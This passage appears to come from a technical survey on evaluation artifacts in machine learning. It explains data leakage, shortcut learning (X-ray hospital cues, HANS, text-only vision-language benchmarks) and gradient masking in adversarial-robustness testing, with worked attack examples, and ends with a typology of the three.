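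Some authors would call these hospital cues leakage. In *Breast Cancer Identification*, Perlich, Melville and colleagues report that they won a 2008 contest partly by discovering that a patient's identification number helped to predict cancer. The number contains no information about the patient's tissue, so its predictive value presumably came from how the organizers had assembled the data. The same team's later paper on the contest, *Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues), discusses information leakage first. Princeton University's list of papers with leakage includes all 62 from a review of COVID-19 imaging models, while DeGrave and colleagues describe the same kind of model as a case of shortcut learning.

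Much of this disagreement is about how the terms are defined. Leakage is a route by which information reaches the model, while a shortcut is a rule the model learns, so a single case can involve both. It helps to ask whether the cue the model relies on would be available in real use and whether it would still predict the answer there.

A cue that would not be available when the model is used is a leak. Zech and colleagues mention that X-rays labeled with a collapsed lung often show the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A model that looks for tubes could miss the condition in a patient who has just arrived at the emergency department and has not yet been treated. The tube results from the diagnosis, like the blood-pressure drugs in the study that predicted high blood pressure.

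The hospital's mark in the pneumonia study, by contrast, is a shortcut without a leak. Every X-ray from that hospital has the mark, and the hospital's high pneumonia rate is real. If doctors used the model only at those two hospital systems, with the same mix of patients, an AUC of 0.931 would be an accurate forecast of its performance. The model would still be worse at detecting pneumonia from the lungs than that figure suggests.

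The COVID-19 collections and the patient numbers fall between leakage and shortcut learning. The cue would be available in real use, but it is connected to the answer only because of how the dataset was assembled. Both names fit, but "leakage" suggests fixing the data collection, while "shortcut" suggests fixing what the model has learned.

### Word overlap in language inference

In *natural language inference*, a model decides whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. A model that answers "yes" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second will answer "yes" to both pairs and get the second one wrong.

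McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that models were using this rule. The training set of MNLI, then a standard benchmark for the task, had 2,158 examples that supported the rule and only 261 that contradicted it. The researchers built a test set, HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates. The rule gives the wrong answer for half of the pairs.

BERT, a leading language model at the time, scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS, depending on the type of sentence, it was right on 95% to 99% of the pairs where the rule works but on only 4% to 16% of those where the rule fails. Guessing would have given 50%. Putting the averages into the formula above (a = 0.97, b = 0.12) shows how this failure could go unnoticed on MNLI. With MNLI's proportion of supporting examples, p = 0.89, the model would score about 88% on pairs with complete word overlap. With HANS's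 proportion, p = 0.5, it would score 55%.

The difficulty of HANS does not by itself explain BERT's poor results. Crowdworkers found HANS harder than MNLI, averaging 76% correct, but they did about equally well on both halves, and linguists averaged 97%. BERT could also learn the task. After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar examples to its training data, BERT solved HANS almost perfectly, while its MNLI score barely moved, from 84.1% to 84.4%. MNLI scores therefore could not distinguish a model that relied on word overlap from one that had largely stopped doing so.

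The improvement was partly specific to the templates. When the researchers left some sentence types out of the additional training data, BERT often failed on them. It got 0% on passive sentences where the correct answer was "yes", probably because the remaining passive examples all had the answer "no" and BERT learned a new shortcut from them.

In *UNMASK* (2026), an ordinarily trained BERT still scores only about 1% to 10% on the pairs where the rule fails. *UNMASK* also compares correction methods. The best of those that preserved BERT's accuracy on the half where the rule works raised its overall HANS score from 52% to 65%.

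Newer and much larger models can do better. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on HANS. The models did poorly when given no solved examples and much better when given a few. Contamination is unlikely to explain the higher scores, because the team found almost no HANS text in the training data of two similar models it had trained itself. But the overall scores combine the two halves of HANS, and solved examples may help a model recognize the templates, so the results do not show that the models avoid the shortcut.

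### Shortcuts available to current vision-language models

Models that take both images and text can often find the answer in the text alone. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examines benchmarks that test whether a model can tell when an image does not contain the answer to a question. In one part of the MM-UPD benchmark, a simple classifier given only the question identified the unanswerable items with an AUC of 1.00. The designers had created these items by removing answer options or using standard templates, which left a recognizable pattern in the wording. In part of TUBench, another benchmark, a classifier could reach the same AUC from the images alone, because the designers had masked portions of them. These results show that a shortcut is available, but not that any particular model uses it.

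Other researchers have tested the models themselves by withholding the images or video. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Gemma4-31B answered every question correctly on a five-option counting task without seeing an image. The options had a fixed layout, so the model could use their positions to choose an answer. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports that Gemini-3.1-Pro scored between 58% and 63% on three video benchmarks without any video.

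Models can score well without the images or video for different reasons. In *VMMU* (2025), a set of Vietnamese exam questions, commercial models averaged 51% without the images, about twice the level of chance. *VMMU* attributes this to eliminating implausible options and knowing the subject, not to contamination, whereas *Watch Before You Answer* suggests that contamination may contribute to the video scores. A student who knows the subject may also answer a question about a diagram without looking at it, but the score then measures knowledge rather than the ability to read diagrams. A model that scores well without the images may still use them when it has them.

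Benchmark designers can avoid the problem. On the basic version of the questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), the models tested without images scored 5% to 9% without them and 40% to 69% with them.

### Changed test sets that contain the same shortcut

HANS exposed a shortcut because its designers had guessed the rule in advance and wrote test items on which that rule fails. Data from a new hospital may miss a shortcut, because it disrupts only the cues that differ there. Comparing scores across datasets is only one way to look for shortcuts. Steinmann and colleagues divide detection methods into four groups: finding examples that a model learns suspiciously easily, altering the input, examining explanations of the model's decisions, and analyzing causes. They classify remedies by whether they change the dataset, the model, or the way it makes predictions after training.

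In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) studied a hard-to-see shortcut by altering test pictures. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies forming broad shapes and high frequencies forming fine texture. For each of ten classes, they found the 5% of frequencies that mattered most to a network and removed all the others from the test pictures. The network still recognized 80% of the zebras from what was left, but it also labeled 12% of the other pictures as zebras, up from 0.2% before. They concluded that the network was using those frequencies, in this case stripes, as a shortcut.

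They then built a second test set of paintings, sketches, toys and other depictions of related classes. Horses replaced zebras, which removed the stripes, and fishing vessels replaced container ships, which kept a similar texture. The network's average accuracy fell from 92% to 37%, with 3% on horses and 43% on fishing vessels. Wang and colleagues argue that the higher score on fishing vessels gives a false impression of generalization, because the shortcut was still present in those pictures.

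These accuracy figures are weak evidence on their own. The scoring counts "zebra" as the right answer for a horse, so even a network that recognizes zebras very well might score badly. Fire trucks, for which the team found no shortcut, scored 61%, higher than fishing vessels. A network trained on pictures with altered textures provides stronger evidence. It had learned a shortcut for Siamese cats. Given only the frequencies that mattered for that class, it labeled 93% of the tabby cats in the new test set as cats, but also 74% of everything else. The network was clearly still responding to the cue in the new pictures, even though the cue had little to do with being a cat.

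DeGrave and colleagues found the same danger in medicine. Networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam as well at new hospitals as at the original ones, and differences in patient positioning also carried over between collections. If such cues correlate with the diagnosis in both places, they raise the external score too. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Half of the models' performance disappeared on external data, which supports this conclusion, but they did not measure how much of the other half came from cues that both collections shared.

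## Gradient masking: how an attack misses weaknesses that exist

Leaks and shortcuts raise a model's score on a fixed set of test items. A robustness score depends instead on an attack that searches for adversarial examples, usually by following the model's gradients. When gradient masking makes those gradients useless, the attack misses adversarial examples that exist, and the measured robust accuracy is too high.

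An attack can also fail because the evaluator ran it badly. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) lists too few steps, a poor step size and an unsuitable loss function as a pitfall separate from masking. The two overlap, because changing the loss function sometimes gets around masking too. But where the gradient is exactly zero, running the same attack for longer doesn't help.

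### One step of projected gradient descent

A toy model classifies two-pixel pictures, with pixel values between 0 and 1, as cat or not cat. It computes a score s = 10 · (x₁ − x₂) and gives "cat" the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so it predicts "cat" whenever the first pixel is brighter than the second. The picture (0.56, 0.53) shows a cat, and the model classifies it correctly, with s = 0.3 and p ≈ 0.57. The attacker may change each pixel by at most ε = 0.04.

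Each step of PGD moves every pixel by a fixed amount α in whichever direction raises the loss. If this takes the image outside the budget, the projection Π brings it back inside.

With cross-entropy, the loss is −ln p, and its gradient with respect to the two pixels is (−10 · (1 − p), 10 · (1 − p)), or about (−4.3, 4.3). Darkening the first pixel and brightening the second would raise the loss. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, (−1, 1). With a step size α of 0.03, the new picture is (0.53, 0.56), which is within the budget, so Π doesn't change it. The score is now −0.3, and the model no longer classifies the picture as "cat". A second step would lead to (0.50, 0.59), which Π would move back to (0.52, 0.57), the edge of the allowed region.

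Now suppose a defender rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before the model sees it. The original picture becomes (0.6, 0.5), which the model classifies correctly with more confidence than before. The changed picture becomes (0.5, 0.6), which the model still gets wrong, so the same adversarial example works. But PGD can no longer find it. A tiny change to 0.56 does not change its rounded value, so the slope of the rounding step is zero. The slopes of successive operations multiply, which makes the whole gradient zero. PGD steps by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so it never changes the picture. Starting from a random point would sometimes work with two pixels, but rarely with thousands.

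A saturated output has the same effect, even when the input isn't rounded. Multiplying the toy model's score by 1,000 doesn't change how it classifies any picture, so its adversarial examples stay the same. But s is now 300 for the original picture, and e^(−300) is too small for the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use, so the computer stores p as exactly 1 and the gradient as exactly 0.

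### The origin of the term

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues introduced the term "gradient masking" for defenses that produce a model without useful gradients. Their example is a nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training picture and so has no gradient for an attack to follow.

They also showed a way around it. The attacker sends inputs to the target, notes the labels it returns, and trains a *substitute* network to imitate it. The attacker then makes adversarial examples for the substitute, whose gradients are intact, and tries them on the target. Such examples often *transfer*, meaning they fool both models. When the team did this to a network hosted by the company MetaMind, 84% of the examples fooled it.

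The team tried the same approach on *defensive distillation*, a leading defense at the time, which trains a second network on the probabilities output by a first. A one-step attack failed when the team ran it directly on the distilled network, but succeeded when they ran it on a substitute and fed the resulting inputs to the distilled network.

Distillation worked like the multiplication by 1,000 in the toy example. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that it enlarges the inputs to the *softmax*, the final operation that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. They shrank those inputs during the attack and made two other small changes. The attack could then make the network assign 96.4% of handwritten digits to a wrong class of the attacker's choice, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. They concluded that distilled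 networks were no more resistant to such attacks than unprotected ones.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use *obfuscated gradients* to mean masking that results from a defense's design rather than masking that a network learns in training. They describe three kinds and a remedy for each.

*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, either because the defense contains a non-differentiable operation such as rounding or because its arithmetic is unstable. A network computes its answer in a forward pass, from picture to output, and its gradient in a backward pass, from output to picture. The attacker can get around the problem by replacing the operation with a differentiable approximation only in the backward pass. For the toy model, the attacker keeps the rounding in the forward pass but treats it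 in the backward pass as if it returned its input unchanged, with a slope of 1. The gradient is then about (−2.7, 2.7), and PGD finds the adversarial example in one step.

Athalye and colleagues call this *backward pass differentiable approximation*, or BPDA. Its gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. Using the stand-in in both passes is simpler, but it had no effect on one defense and was many times less effective than BPDA against another.

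A poor stand-in can cause masking. The network in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) makes a hard selection in the forward pass and uses a soft version of it for gradients. Its designers found that the soft version was a poor approximation, which gave their model obfuscated gradients. They then attacked two related models with better gradients, transferred the results to their own model, and added an attack that uses no gradients. Sometimes the remedy is to calculate the gradients correctly. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, cites incorrect gradients in defenses that clean each picture with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before classifying it.

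*Stochastic gradients* arise when the defense makes random changes each time the model runs. A gradient calculated for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. The attacker therefore aims at the average over the draws, using the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ E[loss(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ loss(f(t(x)), y)]

Here t is the random change. In practice, the attacker averages the gradients from a limited number of draws of t before each step, a technique called *expectation over transformation* (EOT). Ten draws per step were enough against a defense that randomly switched off parts of the network. Another defense randomly resized and padded each picture, and its designers had dismissed an attack over many random patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used such an attack to reduce accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even though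 they counted a picture as misclassified only if the model got it wrong all ten times.

*Exploding and vanishing gradients* come from defenses that repeatedly feed a network's output back in as its next input, usually to clean the picture before classification. The gradient through such a loop is a product of many slopes, so it can become too small or too large for an attacker to use. A hundred slopes of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred slopes of 1.5 multiply to about 4 × 10¹⁷.

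The remedy is *reparameterization*. If g is the cleaning loop, the attacker looks for a function h whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker then searches over z instead of over pixels, and can leave the loop out of the gradient calculation because it doesn't change h(z).

### Nine defenses from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, to see how common the problem was. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. The table gives the accuracy that remained under the new attacks. The datasets and budgets differ, so the rows are not a ranking. Several papers also combined their method with other defenses, but these figures are for the method alone.

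| Defense | What it does | Obfuscated gradients | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Recodes each pixel as zeros and ones | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses, crops or rebuilds the picture | Shattered, some also stochastic | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs by their distance from their neighbors | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomly switches off parts of the network | Stochastic | 0% |
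| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and borders | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the picture toward a more probable one | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the picture with a generator's closest output | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on adversarial examples made with PGD | None | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on examples made for an earlier model | None | 15% |

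Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues report breaking six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. Nine papers from one conference are not enough to estimate how common the problem is across the field, but all nine had passed peer review.

There is less evidence for reparameterization than for the other two remedies. Researchers used it against Defense-GAN to show that adversarial examples exist among the generator's own outputs. These would defeat a perfect version of the defense, but the real version is imperfect and alters even those pictures. The researchers therefore attacked it using a stand-in, which succeeded 45% of the time. They also used a stand-in against PixelDefend. Defense-GAN's 55% accuracy under attack is an upper bound, which a better attack might lower.

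Thermometer encoding was meant to make networks respond less linearly to their input, on the theory that their nearly linear response makes them vulnerable. With ten levels, digit k of a pixel's code is 1 if the pixel's value is greater than k/10 and 0 otherwise, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Ordinary gradient descent does not work on such codes, so its designers built a special attack. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8 on the scale from 0 to 255), the model was 50% accurate under this attack. Accuracy rose to 80% when they also used the attack for adversarial training.

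There was already reason to doubt the 80%. Adversarial examples made for a different model reduced it to 67%, even though an attacker working through another model has less information than one with full access.

Athalye and colleagues replaced digit k, in the backward pass only, with

min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1)

For a pixel value of 0.66, this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding every positive number up to 1 recovers the original code. Unlike the code, the stand-in has a slope of 1 wherever the pixel exceeds the threshold, so PGD has a gradient to follow. The accuracy of the model without adversarial training fell from 50% to 0%, and half the budget was enough to reduce it to 1%. The encoding had therefore added no measurable robustness.

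With adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding had kept 47% at the same budget, so the encoding made the model considerably worse. Mądry and colleagues had designed adversarial training to reduce the worst loss within the budget, which works only if the training attack comes close to finding that loss. The model with thermometer codes was vulnerable to a strong attack because it had been trained against a weak one.

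### Masking that nobody designed

An expert might suspect most of those seven defenses of gradient masking from their descriptions, because they contain jumps, random changes or long loops. But Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, produced severe masking with ordinary components. They placed a small denoising network, the *front end*, before an already trained classifier and trained only the front end, on adversarial examples, for at most one pass through the data and with very small adjustments. Every part of the front end is differentiable, and it has a direct connection from input to output, which normally helps gradients pass through a network.

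The table shows their most extreme case. The classifiers behind the front ends had already gone through adversarial training with a small budget of 2/255. The tests used 500 CIFAR-10 images and a budget of 8/255. In the right-hand column, the system picks one of three such models at random each time it runs.

| Attack | One model | Random choice among three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 94.4% |
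| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| The same, plus Square | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Transfer from the classifiers alone | 15.2% | 18.2% |

*Square*, AutoAttack's random search, uses only the model's outputs, so masked gradients don't stop it. The single model scores 41.0% under the standard AutoAttack suite, which includes Square. AutoAttack's separate version for randomized models averages over the randomness but leaves Square out. Boytsov and colleagues added Square to that version and still measured 90.8%, probably because it is impossible to tell whether the search's last change helped when the model itself keeps changing.

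A simpler attack worked. The front end barely alters a picture, so the researchers attacked the classifiers as if it were not there, then gave the resulting pictures to the complete system. The system's accuracy dropped to 18.2%.

Random choice alone does not defeat AutoAttack. For a mixture of three different kinds of network without front ends, it measured 29%, close to the 30% average when the team attacked each network separately. The false 90.8% therefore required both masking and randomness. RobustBench, the public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, does not accept randomized models, so this system could not have topped it. But anyone can run the package on such a model, and according to Boytsov and colleagues its warning is easy to miss. Their checks found no sign that numerical faults caused the masking, but they do not explain how the training produces it.

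Masking can occur even when nobody has added a defense. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained standard classifiers to distinguish marked from blank bubbles on scanned American ballots. The models were not those of any real voting machine. The hypothetical attacker is a printing company that wants certain bubbles to look blank to voters but count as marked. When they ran PGD on a widely used type of network, ResNet-20, trained only on clear-cut bubbles, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step for all 1,000 bubbles tested.

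The cause was saturation. For one marked image, the network's raw scores, or *logits*, were 49.2 for "marked" and −48.6 for "blank". The softmax raises e to the power of each score, giving about 2.4 × 10²¹ and 8.0 × 10⁻²², and divides each result by their sum. The second number is too small to affect the sum, so the computed probability of "marked" was exactly 1. The probability of "blank" should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but 32-bit numbers lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸, and the computer returned 0. The gradient of the cross-entropy contains the difference between the predicted and correct probabilities as a factor. That difference was (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0), so the entire gradient was zero. A similar-looking image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 still had a usable gradient.

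Mahmood and colleagues solved the problem with a loss based on the difference between the two logits, which skips the softmax. They tested it on a second ResNet-20, which had also trained on ambiguous marks. With the cross-entropy loss, its accuracy appeared to be 65% at a budget of 16/255, and 64% even when the attacker could change every pixel to any value. With the new loss, its accuracy was 0% at every budget tested, down to 4/255.

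The network trained on clear-cut bubbles, by contrast, scored 100% at every budget under the cross-entropy attack and still scored 99.5% at 16/255 and 92% at 32/255 under the better attack. Its score fell to 50% only at 64/255. A model with a zero gradient may therefore still be robust at a given budget, but the failed attack is no evidence of that, even if the score it gives is about right.

Mahmood and colleagues believe they were the first to observe gradient masking in classifiers without a defense. But Boytsov and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained with differential privacy resisted PGD. Differential privacy is meant to protect the people in the training data rather than to stop adversarial examples.

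### Gradients that look meaningful to people

A gradient of exactly zero is easy to notice if somebody prints it out. Masking was harder to suspect in a prominent defense from 2024, because its gradients looked better than those of ordinary networks. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a classifier that processes each picture at four resolutions at once, with random noise, shifts and color changes. Several layers of the network each make their own prediction. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions by taking one of the higher scores for each class, but not the highest, so that an attacker cannot succeed by fooling one layer very strongly. The paper reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, without adversarial training.

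They also proposed that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically produce changes that people can interpret. Attacks on most networks produce changes that look like noise. When they optimized a picture to make their model assign it to a particular class, recognizable features of that class appeared. This suggested that the gradients were sound and that the model had learned to process images somewhat as people do.

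In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested models trained with the published code. These models scored 62% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The larger models that had scored 72% were not public, so the team could not attack them directly. The table shows how accuracy on 100 pictures from each dataset fell as the team improved its attack at a budget of 8/255.

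| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax, then transfer | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Using whichever of this attack and a second one worked better on each picture gave final figures of 11% and 14%. Because the test used only 100 pictures, these figures could be off by several points, but not by nearly enough to support the original claim. All the techniques were already known, and most of the drop came from countering the two sources of masking, by removing CrossMax and averaging over the randomness.

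Zhang and colleagues also plotted the loss around a picture and found a surface full of spikes. Averaging over the randomness revealed a smoother overall shape, but small spikes remained. This probably explains how the gradients could be both meaningful and misleading. An attack that can change a picture without limit can follow the overall shape and draw a cat, whereas one confined to changes of at most 8/255 gets stuck among the spikes. Robust models often have interpretable gradients, but a model with interpretable gradients is not necessarily robust, as an earlier defense called ME-Net had already shown.

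The first version of Zhang and colleagues' report overstated the attack's success. Fort discovered that a programming error had allowed changes ten times the permitted size. Changes that large don't count against a defense, so the original numbers were invalid. For the corrected version, the team saved the altered pictures and checked them with a separate program.

### Whether a masked model is at least harder to attack

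Gradient masking can make an attacker's work harder, but it doesn't fix the model's errors. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, show this with a thought experiment. Take a classifier that reports a 99.9% probability of "airplane", and make it report only the word "airplane". A tiny change to the picture now leaves the output unchanged, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. But the classifier still gets every picture wrong that it got wrong before. The attacker has fewer clues about where the errors are, but can recover those clues by training a smooth model and transferring adversarial examples from it.

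Athalye and colleagues add that a model is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. They also reject evaluations that limit the attacker to a few thousand steps. They are right about robust accuracy, which depends on whether a harmful change exists, not on how hard it is to find. The effort required can still matter in practice, for instance when an attacker has to pay for every query to an online service. A defender who relies on this should claim that attacks take more effort, not that the model is more robust, and should measure that effort using the successful attack that requires the least.

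By that measure, masking often adds very little. The successful attack on the front ends of Boytsov and colleagues took about as much work as an attack on the bare classifiers. The successful attack on the ballot networks required a different loss function. An attacker who knows about the masking can make such a change once and reuse it on every picture.

The same argument appears in privacy research. *Model inversion* attacks try to reconstruct training data from a trained model, and some defenses alter the gradients that these attacks follow. According to *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), this can keep one search method from finding the revealing directions even though they still exist, so a model may appear private only because the evaluation was poor.

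But a model that is hard to attack may also be robust to some degree. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) studied defenses that compress and reconstruct each picture before classifying it. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy under adaptive attack at a budget of 8/255 was only 0.24% with ordinary JPEG compression, but about 21% with two compression methods that fill in realistic detail. Räber and colleagues argue that the higher accuracy is not due to masking, and their attacks included one that took its gradients from a network trained to imitate the compression. However, their attacks usually ran for only 10 steps, compared with hundreds in Zhang and colleagues' work, so longer attacks might lower the 21% considerably.

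## A typology of the three artifacts

Data leakage, shortcuts and gradient masking can all make a mediocre model look good, but each undermines a different conclusion that researchers draw from a test score. Leakage affects conclusions about how the model will perform on new pictures, shortcuts affect conclusions about whether it has a skill, and gradient masking affects conclusions about what an attacker could achieve. Each conclusion rests on an assumption that the score alone cannot confirm.

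### Where each inference breaks

Suppose a model labels 82% of its test pictures correctly, and a researcher concludes that it will do about as well on new pictures of the same kind. The researcher is assuming that the model is independent of the test set, which is false when there is data leakage.

The researcher may go further and conclude that the model recognizes animals. This assumes that a model cannot score so well on such pictures any other way. But it could be using a shortcut, so the conclusion can be false even when 82% is an accurate forecast of its score on new pictures.

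A claim of robustness, unlike a claim of accuracy, requires an inner maximization, because robust risk is calculated from the worst loss over all allowed changes to a picture. The evaluator knows only the worst loss that an attack has found, and gradient masking causes the attack to stop well short of the maximum.

| Artifact | Kind of claim | What fails | Where the fault lies | Is the number wrong? |
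|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | An average: how often the model will be right on new data | The test data are not independent of the model | Data | Yes, as an estimate of accuracy on new data |
| Shortcut | A skill: what the model can do | High accuracy on the test distribution does not require the skill | Task | No, only its interpretation |
| Gradient masking | An absence: no allowed change causes an error | The attack misses the maximum it is looking for | Search | Yes, as an estimate of robust accuracy, though it is still a valid upper bound |

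The last column depends on what the number is supposed to estimate. In all three cases, the number itself is calculated correctly. With leakage, 82% is the model's true accuracy on those particular pictures but a wrong forecast. With gradient masking, a robust accuracy of 60% can be the model's true accuracy against one attack but a terrible estimate of its robust accuracy. With a shortcut, the number is also accurate as a forecast.

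In the column on where the fault lies, the table lists the search for masking, because a better search would have exposed the weakness, and the task for shortcuts, because a task that required the skill would have exposed the shortcut. These entries are not the causes, since masking is a property of the model and a shortcut is a rule that the model has learned.

More than one of these artifacts can affect the same result. Robust accuracy is an average over test images, so, like clean accuracy, it needs independent test data, and a leak could inflate it even if the attack were perfect. A single cue can also cause two of the artifacts, as in the COVID-19 datasets where an image's source predicted the diagnosis.

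### One classifier with all three artifacts

An invented example shows how the artifacts can coexist. A team trains a classifier to sort photographs into ten kinds of animal and tests it on 1,000 images. By accident, 100 of these also appear in the training set. The classifier gets all 100 copies right and 80% of the other 900 images, so the team reports

(100 × 100% + 900 × 80%) / 1,000 = 82%

The better forecast for new images is 80%.

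In most of these photographs, the animal stands against a background typical of its kind, such as grass for cows. The background fits the animal in 90% of the unseen test images. The classifier is right on 85% of those but on only 35% of the rest:

0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35% = 80%

If somebody paired animals and backgrounds at random, one background in ten would still fit by chance, since there are ten kinds. Accuracy would then be

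0.1 × 85% + 0.9 × 35% = 40%

The team also claims that its classifier is robust. Under a weak attack, the classifier still labels 540 of the 900 unseen images correctly, a robust accuracy of 60%. Under an attack suited to this model, it labels only 18 correctly, or 2%. For each of the 522 images that make up the difference, the weak attack missed a change that makes the classifier err.

| Artifact | How the gap arises | Gap in percentage points |
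|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | Share of copies × extra accuracy on copies: 0.1 × (100 − 80) | 2 |
| Shortcut | Drop in the share of fitting backgrounds × extra accuracy where they fit: 0.8 × (85 − 35) | 40 |
| Gradient masking | Robust accuracy under the weak attack minus that under the suitable one: 60 − 2 | 58 |

The sizes are invented and measure different things, so they don't show which artifact is worse in practice. The 2 points are an error in a forecast. The 40 points are the difference between two correct forecasts for different kinds of image. The weak attack overstated robustness by at least 58 points, and possibly by as much as 60, because the better attack may also have missed some harmful changes.

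The leak would be hard to detect from the overall accuracy. With 1,000 images, chance alone moves the measured accuracy by about 1.2 points (one standard deviation), so 82% is hard to distinguish from 80%. Comparing accuracy on the copies with accuracy on the unseen images reveals far more. A classifier that is right 80% of the time would get about 80 of 100 images right, give or take 4, so a perfect score on the copies is very unlikely to be luck, although the copied images might be easier than the others.

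When a classifier relies on a shortcut, it has no single corrected accuracy, because accuracy depends on which images the team cares about. The 40% score is not this classifier's "true" ability to recognize animals either, because random backgrounds mislead it nine times out of ten. On a plain gray background, which neither helps nor misleads, the classifier would probably score between 35% and 85%.

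Collecting another 100,000 images in the same way would make every percentage more precise, but it would leave all three gaps as they are.

### Easy tests and hard searches

It is only partly true that leakage makes the test easy and that masking makes the search for adversarial examples hard.

The 100 copied images are easy only for a model that trained on them. Another team's classifier would score about the same on them as on any others. Leakage therefore affects only the score of the model exposed to it, whereas an easy test raises every model's score. The autism study that left out borderline cases had an easy test but no leakage. Leaked items are not always easier in practice. When Vangala and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the test set of brain scans, the average score rose slightly.

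Masking makes one kind of search fail, but other kinds may remain easy, as they did against the masked models of Boytsov and colleagues. Calling the failed search "hard" also suggests that more effort would succeed, which is false when the gradient is exactly zero.

The slogan omits shortcuts, which make the intended skill unnecessary and can occur in a test that people find difficult. Still, it correctly directs an auditor to the data for leakage and to the attack for gradient masking.

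A skeptic might object that gradient masking needs no category of its own, because a weak attack is just an easy test. The objection has some merit, since accuracy under 20 steps of PGD is well defined and an evaluator can measure it correctly. On this view, the only mistake is to overinterpret the result, and the solution is to set a harder test.

If you know an exam was easy, the score still estimates how the student would do on other easy questions, which may be useful. But almost nobody wants to know how a model performs on the pictures a weak attack produces, because a real attacker can use a better attack. A claim of robustness is about the worst allowed picture, and the weak attack's pictures can't be used as a sample to estimate that worst case.

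An attack produces new pictures for each model, unlike an exam, which gives every student the same questions. The same attack can be strong against one model and nearly useless against another, which makes comparisons unreliable. For example, Uesato and colleagues used stronger attacks, including SPSA, which needs no gradients from the model. SPSA changes every pixel slightly up or down at random, tries the opposite changes, and estimates a slope from the difference in loss.

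| Defense | Dataset and budget | Accuracy in the original kind of test | Accuracy under stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | Below 10% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | Just under 47% |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |

PixelDefend scored 28 points higher than adversarial training in the original tests, but at least 30 points lower under the stronger attacks. A test that is merely too easy can hide differences among the best defenses, but it would not normally rank one of the weakest first.

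The guided denoiser, which tries to remove an attacker's changes before classification, is a rare case in which the size of the search error is known exactly. A better attack reduced its robust accuracy to zero, the lowest possible value, so the original figure was 75 points too high. For adversarial training, the results prove only that the original figure was at least slightly too high, and a still better attack might reveal a larger error.

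If an evaluator prepares a fixed list of altered pictures in advance and gives it to every model, the list is an ordinary test set, and the score is a fair estimate of performance on similar pictures. The evaluation becomes a failed search only when somebody uses the score to claim that no harmful picture exists.

### Artifacts that lower scores

An evaluation artifact can also make a model look worse than it is, as when hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct repairs. The fault there was in the *grader*, the program or person that decides whether an answer is right, and not in the independence of the data or in a search.

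Angulo and colleagues distinguish contamination, in which the model has gained information about the answer, from grader faults, in which something affects how the grader treats a fixed answer. They separate the two because the remedies differ, and isolating a model from the answers does not fix a bad grader.

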